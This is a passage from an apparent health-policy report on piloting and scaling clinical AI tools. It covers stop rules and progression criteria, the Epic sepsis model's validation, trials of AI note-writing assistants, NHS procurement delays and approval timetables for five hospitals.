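Randomising patients or days would probably make the pilot research, with the approvals that requires, and a small pilot would still be too small to measure time to diagnosis, the outcome that matters most. Woznitza and colleagues calculated that detecting a ten-day cut would take 265 cancers in each group. If 0.6% of X-rays lead to a cancer diagnosis, that is about 88,000 X-rays, or almost 11 months' work for all five hospitals. The committee will probably have to base its decision on the time to CT, and should agree beforehand that this is good enough. If CT waits don't shorten, reordering the list is unlikely to speed up diagnosis. If they do, the committee still has to judge whether later steps, such as biopsies and clinic appointments, can keep pace.

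### Criteria agreed before the start

Progression criteria turn these measures into a decision. Each criterion needs a measure, a threshold, a time window, an owner and a response that everyone has agreed in advance. "Radiologists find the tool helpful" would not work as a criterion because it includes none of these.

Wang and Wang separate three kinds of threshold. A stop rule suspends the tool and starts an investigation. A progression criterion is the minimum for expansion, and a safe pilot that misses it can carry on while the team changes something. A value target compares the tool with the current way of working. For the X-ray tool, a plan might include these:

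| Kind | Measure and threshold | Window | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rule | A result appears against the wrong patient | Any time | Clinical safety officer | Switch the tool off that day and investigate |
| Stop rule | Unflagged images wait at least 24 hours longer than before the pilot | Each week | Lead radiologist | Put the reading list back in its usual order and investigate |
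| Progression criterion | Radiologists read 80% of flagged images within four hours | Months two to four | Lead radiologist | At 60% to 80%, change the rota and measure again; below 60%, don't expand |
| Value target | Median time from suspicious X-ray to CT is three days shorter than on days without flags | Whole pilot | Head of imaging | If the gain is smaller, the committee decides whether it justifies the cost |

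The three-day figure comes from LungIMPACT, whose researchers chose it as the smallest gain that would matter to patients. The other numbers are illustrations, and the hospitals would have to set their own.

In Wang and Wang's scheme, no benefit can make up for a breached stop rule. Their examples for generative AI include a statement about the wrong patient in a signed discharge summary, and identifiable data sent outside the approved system. If a committee could weigh such an event against minutes saved, it would usually favor the savings, because they add up to thousands of minutes and recur every day. Patients also bear the risk of a tool that saves doctors time.

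A breach of a rule like this only pauses the tool while someone finds the cause. Patients who would benefit from the tool go without it in the meantime, which would be a serious objection if a breach ended the project. For an X-ray list, radiologists go back to reading images in the order they used before the tool.

A stop rule also needs a way of detecting the event that triggers it. If the hospitals check 300 of the assistant's notes and find no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a group that signs 10,000 notes a month would have 100 such errors. The sample size belongs in the plan alongside the rule.

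A pilot can also miss its thresholds for progression by chance. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* therefore favours a traffic-light system, with a middle band for results that call for changes. It was written for small trials that test whether a larger one is feasible, but hospital pilots have the same problem. *Recruitment for a digitally based follow-up program* describes a pilot trial for people with chronic lung disease that was to go ahead if at least half of the invited practices took part, stop if a quarter or fewer did, and consider changes in between. Most pilot trials don't use a traffic-light system. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* found a single cut-off in 133 of 160 publications and traffic lights in 20.

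Wang and Wang name five decisions that the evidence can support: pilot, modify, scale, sustain or stop. A hospital can return to "modify" or "stop" at any time, and it can scale at one site or in one department while another is still making changes. Nobody has tested whether committees that use the scheme make better decisions. Wang and Wang describe it as their own unvalidated synthesis, based on 17 studies that they chose partly by judgement, and it contains no numerical thresholds. The distinction between stop rules and value targets is still worth borrowing, because it adds no expense and helps a hospital settle an argument before anyone has a reason to want the tool to pass.

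### How pilots mislead

| Failure | How it shows | What to do at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Only volunteers use the tool | High satisfaction, with no figure for the share of eligible staff who use it | Count everyone eligible, and question those who refuse or give up |
| Extra staff during the pilot | Waits also shorten for patients the tool didn't affect, or lengthen when the staff leave | Keep staffing the same, or add the same staff to the comparison group |
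| Measures chosen afterwards | The report leads with a result that the plan doesn't mention | Give the committee a dated plan with one main measure |
| No comparison group | Every gain is "since we introduced the tool" | Choose comparison sites or days, and collect their data from the first day |
| No budget past the end date | The licence runs out before the results are ready | Name who would pay for the next year, and on what result |

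Volunteers are a particular problem in a pilot of the assistant, because doctors who struggle with typing will sign up first and those who dislike the drafts will quietly stop using them. Wang and Wang describe a German hospital where 322 people registered for a language model and 91 completed a survey about it. Of those 91, 44% said it saved them at least half an hour a week. That is about 40 people, or one in eight of those registered, and the survey has no data on the 231 who didn't complete it.

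Satisfaction can also rise when a tool saves no time. In a five-week pilot of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used the drafts for 20% of their replies and reported less exhaustion, but spent no less time reading and writing. A hospital might reasonably pay for a tool that reduces exhaustion, but it shouldn't count this result as time for extra appointments.

Choosing measures late is risky because each usually has several defensible versions. LungIMPACT measured the time to CT in more than one way. The median was 53 days across all scans, since many patients had a CT months later for an unrelated reason, and 8 days among scans within 14 days of the X-ray. Neither version showed a difference between the groups, but in a smaller pilot one version could show a gain by luck, and a team that hadn't chosen its measure in advance would probably report that one.

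The budget problem arises partly because NICE says that money for these X-ray tools should come from the supplier, research or non-core NHS funds, all of which tend to be temporary. Wang and Wang found that only one of their 17 studies reported what implementation cost. The Grampian evaluation put the extra cost at £3.59 per X-ray, which would be about £359,000 a year for the five hospitals, but this included changes besides the tool.

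The plan also has to say what happens between the end date and the last diagnoses. After four months of live use, the committee would have the reading times and most of the CT waits, but the last cancer diagnoses would take another six months. The two hospitals could keep the tool on, with the stop rules in force and someone paying for the licence, or switch it off and go back to the old reading order until the committee meets.

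## From pilot results to full rollout

Hospitals have sometimes skipped the pilot and begun full use without local evidence, and one of the most widely used AI tools in American medicine spread that way.

### A sepsis model that spread before independent testing

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if staff start antibiotics early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

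In the 2021 paper *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's area under the curve, the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, was 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Among the patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged.

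Much of the gap between Epic's results and the University of Michigan's came from what each counted as a success. Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained that way learns to predict what doctors have already noticed, so Michigan left out scores that came after a doctor had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. One of the Michigan researchers agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said the two sides had defined sepsis differently. But a hospital buys an alert to learn something its doctors don't know, so Michigan's test is more relevant to a committee.

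Results at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined data on more than 920,000 patients and found an average of 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at all four, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Sites still differed, though. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a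 score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses. Staff would also receive 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

The model's early spread also made the new version harder to test. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for care. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which could make the model look more accurate than it is.

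Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts avoided that problem by running the second version silently at its nine hospitals before considering its use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 198,494 visits. At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each case found. The area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early sign that someone suspects sepsis.

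In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model. Some may have checked it locally and found it good enough. None of these studies measured whether patients did better, which probably depends on who receives the alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised test in one emergency department that paired a sepsis flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours rather than 3.0, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital.

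### Note-writing assistants: what the trials found

Hospitals have much better evidence on note-writing assistants, including two randomised trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at UCLA in Los Angeles, and *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports one at UW Health in Wisconsin. The largest comparison covers five American health systems but was not randomised (Mass General Brigham, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*). Two smaller studies cover one medical group (*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*) and six health systems (*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*).

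| Where | Who took part | Time on notes | Clinician strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 238 doctors, randomised to one of two products or neither for two months | 9.5% less with Nabla; no significant change with Microsoft's DAX | Survey scores suggested less with either product |
| UW Health | 66 clinicians, randomised to start in one of three waves | About 30 minutes less a day | High work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4% |
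| Five health systems | More than 1,800 users and 6,770 colleagues without the tool | 16 minutes less a day | Not reported |
| One medical group | 79 clinicians in a pilot | 13.6 minutes less a day among frequent users | No significant change in burnout |
| Six health systems | 263 clinicians, before and after 30 days of use | Less time on notes after hours | Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% |

The time savings are real but small. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 16 minutes is less than a minute per patient. The Wisconsin figure is the largest, but excluding the most extreme 0.5% of measurements reduces it to about 20 minutes. Clinicians in the single medical group believed they were saving hours a week, but the record system's logs showed about one hour.

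Clinicians report less burnout with the assistant, but Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, thinks the time savings are unlikely to account for the change. Doctors may benefit from looking at the patient instead of the screen, which a log doesn't measure. They can also usually tell whether they have the assistant, so enthusiasm could affect their survey answers. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, rates the evidence on documentation time as low certainty and finds that a new setting could plausibly see no effect on burnout.

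The trials were too small to measure rare, serious errors. UCLA's doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, 7,966 sampled notes scored an average of 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, but it is hard to tell from an average how bad the worst notes were. Wang and Wang cite a study of rehabilitation discharge summaries in which AI drafts cut the median writing time from 23 minutes to 10. However, 9 of the 11 summaries that reviewers checked for safety contained an error.

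### What the health systems and NHS England decided

UW Health expanded its ambient AI assistant after a trial from August 2024 to March 2025. About 800 clinicians now use it, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Savings on human scribes paid for part of the expansion. The number of clinicians with a remote scribe has fallen from 250 to 35, which has cut costs by $4.4 million, a saving that isn't available to hospitals that never paid for scribes.

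The Wisconsin researchers also kept monitoring the tool because the supplier can update it without notice. They check the daily measurements over rolling two-week periods, and an unexpected change prompts an investigation. UCLA likewise planned to use its trial to guide a rollout across its health system, according to the registration in Tundra Space's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*.

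NHS England encouraged every organisation to adopt the tools at once. In January 2026 it opened its supplier registry with 19 companies. Its announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), cites a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. With an assistant, appointments were 8.2% shorter, clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. The announcement gives no details of the comparison behind these figures. It also estimates that the tools save up to two or three minutes per consultation. That is several times the average saving in the American studies, partly because clinicians in those studies used the tool in only some of their visits.

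In its planning framework, NHS England tells organisations to deploy the assistants "at pace", but leaves each to choose and check a product. The registry has since grown to 30 suppliers. To join, a company must show evidence of benefit, but a case study is enough, according to a procurement notice on Find a Tender. In mid-2026 NHS England's chief digital officer told Digital Health News that guidance would favour assistants that work inside the electronic patient record, because staff struggle to move notes out of standalone ones (*NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*).

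Guidance on evaluation was not ready when the rollout began. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* promises templates for business cases, hazard logs and safety cases during 2026 and 2027. In *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, Health Innovation West Midlands, a regional body that helps the NHS adopt new technology, describes the technology's effect on cost and safety as "still not well understood".

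A clinician reviews each draft and a hospital can stop using the tool, so an early rollout is easier to defend than it would be for a sepsis alert. But hospitals need to collect their own results, or the NHS will know little more after the rollout than it did before. A region could make this easier by choosing one product. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reports that NHS England's Midlands region has selected Heidi Healthcare as its only supplier. The region's hospitals could pool their error reports, although a faulty update could reach all of them on the same day.

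### NICE's conditional route

NICE's early value assessments are quicker than its full reviews and cover products that look promising but have important gaps in their evidence. NICE can allow the NHS to use a product for a limited period while the supplier and hospitals fill those gaps, or it can restrict the product to research. If it allows use, it publishes a plan that lists the missing evidence and explains how to collect it. At the end of the period, NICE reviews the results and decides whether to recommend routine use.

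In January 2025 NICE gave this conditional backing to four AI tools that help staff find fractures on X-rays in urgent care. A health professional still has to review every image.

Chest X-ray software did not get the same backing. In September 2023 NICE advised against using it for clinical decisions, and the 2025 review did not change that advice. The LungIMPACT result has since made NICE's caution look reasonable. But hospitals don't have to follow NICE's advice, and many use such tools.

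Conditional backing lets patients benefit sooner and produces evidence from ordinary hospitals instead of a few enthusiastic ones. The risk is that a supplier with paying customers has less reason to fund a study that might produce unfavourable results. The five hospitals can reduce that risk by writing the evidence plan into the contract, so that the supplier must provide the data for as long as it collects the licence fee.

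### Why pilots stall

Many tools do well in a pilot and go no further. A common explanation is that the pilot had a project team and a grant, but no department owned the tool afterwards, nobody was responsible for it or had the authority to change it, and there was no budget once the grant ran out. On this view, a hospital should settle accountability, ownership and funding before the pilot starts.

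Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, argue that hospitals work out how to govern a tool by dealing with the problems that come up in use, and that most pilots end before those problems appear. They studied 18 months of records from a large teaching hospital in China's Hebei province. The hospital introduced three tools: a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment, one that suggests treatments to cancer teams, and one that predicts the level of an antidepressant in the blood. The chatbot handled more than 24,000 conversations across five outpatient departments. The hospital suspended one of the tools because it was unclear who could authorise changes to the model, a problem that might never have come up in a short pilot.

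The hospital's history partly supports the other side. Before wider use, the hospital created an AI laboratory with a formal mandate and decision rights, and it filed the cancer tool's algorithm with the national regulator before clinicians used it. It therefore settled ownership and permission early and worked out the finer rules later. Tian and colleagues also studied only the hospital where they work and did not compare it with pilots that had stalled.

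Long use does not by itself produce good governance. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic sepsis model for years, and many stayed on the first version long after independent researchers had found it weak. UW Health, by contrast, set up technical workflows and governance in a separate phase before the randomised trial, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025).

These cases suggest that before a pilot, a hospital needs an owner, a budget and someone with the power to stop the tool, but can't write every rule in advance. The five hospitals could list each problem in the pilot that nobody had the authority to solve. The committee would then assign each one to a person before approving any expansion.

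Sometimes a pilot goes no further because the hospital has learned that the tool isn't worth buying, though both explanations treat any pilot that stops there as a failure. Stanford's assessors stopped four of six proposals before implementation, mostly because of cost and scale. A count of stalled pilots is weak evidence about governance unless someone separates the good tools from the rest.

### What the scaling decision has to add

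Even a pilot that meets all its progression criteria shows only how the system works for the sites and people that took part. Hospitals that volunteer are often the best prepared, and the Epic results show how much a model's performance can change between sites. The three hospitals that did not pilot the X-ray tool could run it silently for some weeks while the pilot sites carry on. The group should then choose a threshold for each hospital, or at least check that a shared one works at all five.

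The users also change in a full rollout. UW Health's trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the assistant, had completed the training and saw at least 20 patients a week, but a full rollout reaches doctors who meet none of these criteria. In the five-system study, only 32% of users had the assistant on for more than half of their visits. Training can raise that share, but staff leave, so hospitals have to budget for it every year.

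Wang and Wang list costs that the licence price leaves out, including integration, training, staff time spent checking output, incident response and maintenance. They also distinguish between time saved, extra capacity and cash. A doctor who saves 16 minutes a day across 20 patients usually can't see another patient. Clinicians in the five-system study each saw half an extra patient a week, which brought in about $167 a month per clinician. An English hospital might earn nothing extra from the same increase. The Health Innovation Network's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2026), published on 2 December, recommends ways to turn the saved time into benefits for patients and services.

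Suppose the group has 400 doctors who each hold clinics 200 days a year, and a licence costs £1,200 a year. With an average saving of 16 minutes a day, the group would pay £480,000 for about 21,300 hours, or £22.50 an hour. Frequent users in the five-system study saved three times as much documentation time. If that means three times as much as the other users, they saved about 29 minutes a day and the others about 10. Licensing only the 128 most frequent users would then cost £153,600 and keep nearly 60% of the saved hours. The group can't know in advance who those doctors are, but it could give everyone a licence for three months and withdraw any that go unused.

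The X-ray tool may create extra work for a department that didn't buy it. At the rates assumed in planning the pilot, flagged patients would need about 2,400 CT scans a year across the group, though some would have had a scan anyway. During the pilot, a hospital with a long queue could send patients to one of the three hospitals without the tool. After full rollout, all five hospitals would have extra scans to do, so the committee needs a forecast for the whole group from the head of imaging.

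A committee can approve a limited rollout instead of all five hospitals or none. Wang and Wang recommend that it approve a specific scope, name who monitors the tool and who can stop it, record what is still uncertain, and set a date to review the decision. The scope can exclude specialties that the assistant doesn't suit well. TIME magazine reports that a paediatrician found most visits consisted of physical examination, which the assistant can't record, and that a palliative care doctor found it weak on psychological and spiritual matters.

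For the five hospitals, the decision might look like this:

| Tool and place | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray tool, the two pilot hospitals | Keep using it | A breach of a stop rule, or CT waits that grow for other patients |
| X-ray tool, a hospital with spare CT capacity | Run it silently for six weeks, then switch it on | Too many flags, or missing images, during the silent weeks |
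| X-ray tool, two hospitals with long CT queues | Wait | A new scanner or more staff to run the existing ones |
| Assistant, general outpatient clinics | Offer it to all doctors for three months | Withdraw licences from doctors who rarely use it |
| Assistant, paediatrics and palliative care | Continue the pilot | Better notes in a random sample of consultations |

The committee can reverse a partial rollout only while the old way of working still exists. Going back would be expensive for UW Health now that most of its remote scribes have gone. The hospitals could wait until the first review date to make similar cuts or sign a five-year licence, although delaying the cuts would also delay the savings.

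## How long approval takes and what sets the pace

The five hospitals could take 14 months or 25 to decide whether to scale up the X-ray tool, even with the same evidence. The supplier already has permission to sell it, so all of that time goes on contracts, paperwork, IT work, meetings and the pilot. The best record of how long these steps take comes from an NHS programme that bought the same kind of tool.

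### The NHS chest diagnostics programme

In July 2023 NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to put AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. The trusts bought the tools through 12 imaging networks, regional bodies that help them share and standardise scanning services. A University College London study, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), covered ten of the networks, three of them in depth. It drew on 51 interviews, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

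| Milestone | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Networks sign contracts | By November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied closely |
| First use in patient care | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| Trusts using the tools | All 66 | 24 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

The three contracts were four, six and ten months late. In June 2025, about 18 months after every network should have signed, 65% of the trusts were using the tools and the other 23 were not.

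The plan allowed four months from launch to contract, but the three networks took 8, 10 and 14 months. It allowed about a month from contract to first use, but their trusts took two to nine months. The network that signed last then needed only four months to go live, perhaps because it had prepared while it waited.

The programme eventually got most of the way to its goal. In July 2026, three years after the launch, Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026) reported that 64 trusts were using AI every day and that AI supported one in three chest X-rays in England.

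### Why the programme ran late

The delays came after suppliers had qualified to bid, so market authorisation was not the obstacle. To qualify, a supplier had to join a national framework by showing that it met the MHRA's requirements, data protection law and a government cybersecurity standard.

Each network held its own competition and had to find radiologists, IT specialists and procurement staff for a panel. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers sent so much technical material that a few networks told panel members to read only the parts in their own field. Few bids took account of the local IT systems, and panel members thought that a demonstration on those systems would have helped. The ten networks received an average of 6.6 bids each and between them chose two of the 16 suppliers.

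Unsuccessful suppliers then slowed the contracts. Every network received queries from them, ranging from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. The networks also could not sign contracts for their trusts. Some appointed a lead trust and had the others agree to adopt its contract, while in other networks each trust did its own contracting. This part of the process added several weeks.

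After a contract was in place, engineers had to connect the tool to each trust's image archive and to the software that runs radiologists' reading lists. These systems differ between trusts, so engineers often had to repeat the work. One network had already standardised its systems and could write the scan-prioritising code only once. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common archive. This delayed the tool but should make the next one easier to install.

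The trusts also ran separate approvals, and many would not or could not process a form that didn't match their own template. Some committees met so rarely that finished documents had to wait for the next meeting. At one trust, the clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting to go through the hazard documents with the team, which sped up approval. Interviewees thought a dedicated project manager made an important difference. Without one, clinical staff arranged meetings and chased signatures on top of their usual work during a busy winter.

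Evaluation also caused delays. The fund released money only to sites that had supplied baseline figures, and seven networks struggled to produce them quickly because they had to link data from separate systems.

Ramsay and colleagues did not measure how many months each problem added, relying instead on what participants told them and what they observed. One of the two networks that stayed out of the study was having serious trouble with its installation, so the interviews may understate the difficulties. This doesn't affect the count of live trusts, which covers all 66.

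Figures from other health systems usually cover only one step. Stanford's team needed about two months to assess each proposed tool in 2024, and UW Health tested its note-drafting assistant for about seven months before the wider rollout. Neither figure includes the time spent buying or connecting the product, so we can't tell from them whether American hospitals are faster overall.

### A timetable for the X-ray tool

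The table below applies these steps to the five hospitals. All durations are assumptions. The columns on the right show the months in which each step takes place.

| Step | Length in months | One step at a time | Preparation during contracting | The same, with two pilot hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 6 | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| Data protection assessment | 2 | 7–8 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Safety file | 2 | 9–10 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
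| Integration with hospital systems | 3 | 11–13 | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| Committee approval | 1 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Silent running | 2 | 15–16 | 8–9 | 8–9 |
| Pilot | 8, or 4 at two hospitals | 17–24 | 10–17 | 10–13 |
| Scaling decision | 1 | 25 | 18 | 14 |

Overlapping the preparation with the contract saves seven months, and a second pilot hospital saves four more because it halves the time to collect enough X-rays. Waiting for the last patients' diagnoses would add as much as six months to every total, unless tests on past cancers have already established the tool's sensitivity.

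The shorter timetables depend on conditions that the hospitals don't fully control:

- The group has to settle on a supplier in the first month. If choosing takes three months, the preparation finishes two months later and so does everything after it.
- The supplier has to start connecting its software before anyone has signed. Under the GDPR the hospitals need a contract before the supplier handles patients' images, so the engineers would have to use test images until then. If the supplier refuses to start early, the 18 months become 21.
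- The IT department has to connect both pilot hospitals at the same time. If it can manage only one at a time, the second hospital saves one month instead of four.

The six months allowed for the contract may also be optimistic. If the group took 14 months to sign, as the slowest of the three NHS networks did, the total timetable would grow from 14 months to 22.

In the last two columns, the contract and the preparation both finish in month 6, so shortening only one of them saves no time. Halving the time for the data assessment and safety file would save two months in the first column and none in the others. After month 6 the stages run one after another, so each month the hospitals cut from the committee stage, silent running or the pilot brings the decision a month closer.

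Faster market authorisation would not change any of the columns, because the five hospitals are buying a product that is already on sale. The FDA took a median of 151 days to review the 510(k) devices it authorised in 2024, and halving that time would help a supplier with a new product.

### How local checks multiply

The decision about the other three hospitals comes in month 14, and they still have to install the tool. If each has a different image archive and the IT department connects them one at a time after the decision, the connections take nine months. The last hospital then runs the tool silently for two months, so full rollout comes at the end of month 25. If all five hospitals shared one archive, these three could run the tool silently during the pilot and go live soon after the decision.

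Separate committees add to the wait even when each one is efficient. If a committee meets every three months and the papers are ready on a random date, the average wait is a month and a half. If five hospitals each have such a committee, with unrelated calendars, the average wait for the last one to meet is two and a half months. (For *n* committees, the average is the gap between meetings multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1).) Committees also send papers back. If each has a one in five chance of doing so, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five will, and that hospital then waits another three months.

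A joint meeting of the five committees would remove most of this delay and keep every check. The hospitals could also agree on one template before writing any documents, since the NHS trusts' forms caused problems even where the content was the same.

### Attempts to shorten the path

In July 2025 the British government announced an "innovator passport" for health technology. According to Wired-GOV's *‘Innovator passports’ set to accelerate cutting-edge NHS care*, the passport will end multiple compliance assessments and run on MedTech Compass, a government website that shows NHS buyers which products are available and the evidence for them. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, complained that trusts repeatedly asked suppliers for the same data in different formats, which fits what Ramsay and colleagues saw.

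The passport is still mostly a plan. When the government announced it, ABHI described it as at an early stage of development, with the aim of having a single assessment recognised across the NHS within two years. According to techUK, the programme would include the online store of completed DTAC forms that NHS England is exploring, which would have to keep track of product versions.

The chest programme partly tested the passport idea, because its national framework had already checked each supplier's regulatory status, data protection and cybersecurity once for everyone. The contracts were still late. A passport would cover more than that framework, including the supplier's safety documents, but it can't connect a tool to an image archive or show whether a hospital's CT department can cope.

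It is also unclear whether trusts would accept the passport. ORCHA, a company that reviews health apps and so has an interest in the outcome, argues that DTAC never became properly established because nobody had to use it. ORCHA wants trusts to recognise the passport instead of running their own checks. Matthew Taylor, chief executive of the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations, welcomed the passport but wanted to keep the checks on safety and data protection. He also pointed out that trusts differ in digital maturity, which affects how well they can use a product someone else has approved (Healthcare Management's *Innovator passports to fast-track technology in 10-Year Health Plan*).

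Both have a point, and much of the disagreement goes away if the hospitals ask of each check whether its answer could differ between them:

| Check | Could the answer differ between hospitals? | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's security, product safety case and completed DTAC form | No, if they use the same version | One body for all |
| Data protection assessment | Partly, because staff access and notices to patients vary | One shared draft, which each hospital completes |
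| Hazards in local use | Yes, for example if only one hospital reads unflagged images last | Each hospital, starting from a shared list |
| Integration | Only if their systems differ | One team for each type of archive |
| Silent running | Yes, because patients and machines differ | Each hospital |

Shared buying could save more time than shared paperwork. Ten networks each ran their own competition and ended up with two suppliers between them, so a single national competition might have reached much the same result with far fewer panels. But losing suppliers would have more reason to challenge one large contract, and a challenge would delay every trust at once. A more cautious option is for a few neighbouring trusts to buy together. *Aligning vision and reality*, by Das-Gupta and Begley, describes how four trusts in south-west London took part in what it calls England's largest procurement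 and rollout of note-drafting assistants. The size of the purchase doesn't show whether buying jointly was quicker.

The most promising idea for an X-ray tool is a shared connection, such as the AI Deployment Platform that NHS England is piloting. The platform could send images to AI tools and return the results for many sites from one place (TechRound). If it worked, the five hospitals would not need a separate integration for each archive and tool. However, a fault in the platform could stop flags at every hospital using it, so the hazard log would need an entry for that risk.

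Some delays come from accounting rules, not approval. TechRound cites an ABHI finding that 67% of NHS trusts had capital funds that these rules prevented them from spending. A passport wouldn't help a trust that has finished its checks but can't place the order.

Device regulation is also being reformed. The National Commission concluded that regulation and assurance should become more proportionate and cover a tool's whole life, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). The government plans to publish a timetable for all 44 recommendations by spring 2027, and the MHRA will consult next year on how to classify AI devices (Patient Safety Learning). The government will also explore staged authorisation, which would let the NHS use promising tools earlier under supervision. This could bring new products to hospitals sooner, but wouldn't shorten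 the timetable for an X-ray tool that already has its mark.

### Which delays are worth having

Patients lose out from a delay only if the tool works. Suppose it meets the value target in the hospitals' pilot plan and brings the CT scan forward by three days for the group's roughly 1,000 lung cancer patients a year. Doing the preparation one step at a time takes seven extra months, so about 580 of these patients would each wait three days longer than necessary. The extra months would add no information, because the data assessment and the safety file would have the same contents either way.

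The pilot also delays the benefit, but it can change the decision. While two hospitals run it for four months and the committee takes another month to decide, the other three take about 17,000 X-rays, 170 of them from patients with lung cancer. If the tool works, each of those patients loses the three days it would have saved. If it doesn't, the hospitals avoid a three-year contract that would cost nearly £1.1 million for all five, at the £3.59 per X-ray that the Grampian evaluation reported. They also avoid the extra CT scans and the risk of radiologists neglecting unflagged images.

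Weighing days of waiting against money and scans takes judgement, and a committee that was almost certain the tool worked might skip the pilot. LungIMPACT makes it hard to be that certain about reordering a reading list. A hospital that added CT capacity along with the tool might do better than the trusts in the trial, but it would need its own results to know.

The national programme spent its money before that evidence existed. By the time the trial reported in March 2026, most of the 66 trusts had probably installed their tools. Waiting for the trial would have delayed any benefits it did not measure. The long delay could still have produced useful evidence about patients. Trusts went live at different times over more than a year, so those still waiting could have served as a comparison group, as in a staggered trial. The comparison would have been imperfect, because the dates weren't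 random and the late trusts probably differed from the early ones. It would also have needed good baseline data, which many networks found hard to supply. The next phase of the evaluation is to examine the tools' impact, their costs, and the experiences of patients and staff, according to its protocol, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*.

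In November 2026 England launched a £10 million trial of AI in breast cancer screening, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether the tools improve early detection (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)). If the tools work, women screened without them in those years will miss the benefit. But the trial costs about £14 per woman, and it could answer a question that separate local pilots would be too small to answer.

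The cheapest improvement for the five hospitals is to use the unavoidable six months of contracting to collect data. An analyst could record how long patients at each site wait for a report and a CT scan. The pilot would then have a baseline from before anyone saw a flag, and the head of imaging would know which hospitals had spare scanning capacity before the group paid to connect them.

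## Approval with conditions, updates and withdrawal

By the time the last of the five hospitals goes live in month 25, the X-ray tool may no longer be the product the committee approved. The supplier will probably have released new versions, and the hospitals may have replaced some of their machines. Lawmakers wrote device law mostly for products that stay the same after assessment.

Performance can also change without any change to the software. Octopath, a tool that looks for cancer on tissue slides, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients shifted, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Staff also check a tool less carefully once they trust it.

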